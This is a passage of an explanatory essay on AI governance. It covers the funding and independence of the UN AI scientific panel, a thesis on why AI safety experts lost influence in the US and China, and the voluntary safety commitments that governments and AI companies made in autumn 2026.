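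| Who supports the work | Mainly governments, through voluntary contributions | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund | Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, provide the secretariat |

By Haas's standard, both AI assessments are better protected than the climate panel, since no government can strike out a sentence. But this also makes them easier to ignore, because a government that has approved a summary line by line finds it awkward to reject the science afterwards. The United States did not even approve the list of people who wrote the UN report, so it can ignore the contents without contradicting itself.

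The UN panel's funding and future are less secure. It depends on voluntary donations, and although the donors' names are public, any of them could stop giving. The Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN reaches AI consensus* argued that the panel needs predictable funding and safeguards against conflicts of interest if it is to matter. The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms at the session that begins in September 2027, so the members will publish their next annual report a few months before governments may decide whether the panel continues. That timing could make it harder for members to report that governments might benefit from needing their citizens less.

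### Why AI safety experts lost ground

Independence doesn't help much if the most powerful governments have other priorities. In *Existential Risk*, a thesis at the College of William & Mary, Kalish (2025) asked why the AI safety movement had failed to gain lasting influence in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. He found that the movement had many of the attributes of an epistemic community, but argued that competition between the two countries held it back.

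The American government was receptive to experts under President Biden. Political fragmentation and pressure to deregulate followed, and the government returned to treating AI as a strategic asset. In China, experts held positions in official institutions and the state endorsed principles for AI ethics, but policy put ideological conformity and national security first. Experts in both countries could be heard as long as their advice did not hinder the AI race.

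The American turn was clear in February 2025, a few weeks after the first International AI Safety Report came out. Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit in Paris that restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". Kapoor thought that Vance was partly reacting to people who said AI could only be safe if everyone stopped building it. If so, the experts' own message contributed to the turn, along with competition.

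Kalish's argument is consistent with Haas, who accepted that the distribution of power limits what experts can achieve. A government that ignores a warning for fear of falling behind is also doing what structural risk theory predicts, so the theory explains why its own advocates struggle to influence policy.

But the arms controllers also worked during a great power competition, and a much more dangerous one. They succeeded by showing each side that restraint served its own interest. The period Kalish covers also ends before the Hugging Face breach, after which the White House took up AI safety again, at least to some extent. That suggests the experts lost influence only temporarily.

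### The promises of autumn 2026

On 29 September President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. In early December the White House set deadlines for some of the commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by the end of January.

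The accord slightly eases one structural problem. A company that pays for auditors when its rivals don't is at a disadvantage, and that disadvantage shrinks if six companies pay together. But the auditors will look at what happens inside the companies, and nobody has asked them to examine what work customers hand over to AI. A company could therefore pass every audit while the benefits offices it supplies dismiss the last person able to assess a claim.

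Six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Both promises are about sudden failures, and with so many of the largest competitors absent, the agreement does little to relieve the competitive pressure on those who signed.

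The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has come closest to voicing the structural worry. When the panel published its preliminary report in July, he told governments not to wait, because the more AI advances without shared rules, the less say they and their people will have in the outcome (UN News, 2026). On 23 November he called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). No one has negotiated the framework yet, but he did not limit it to accidents and misuse, so it could include a right to human decisions or a duty to keep the skills needed to take work back from AI.

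The panel's next annual report is due halfway through the year that Guterres has proposed, and panel members may consult outside experts while writing it. Researchers who study structural risk have about five months to show the panel something more definite than a lack of evidence.
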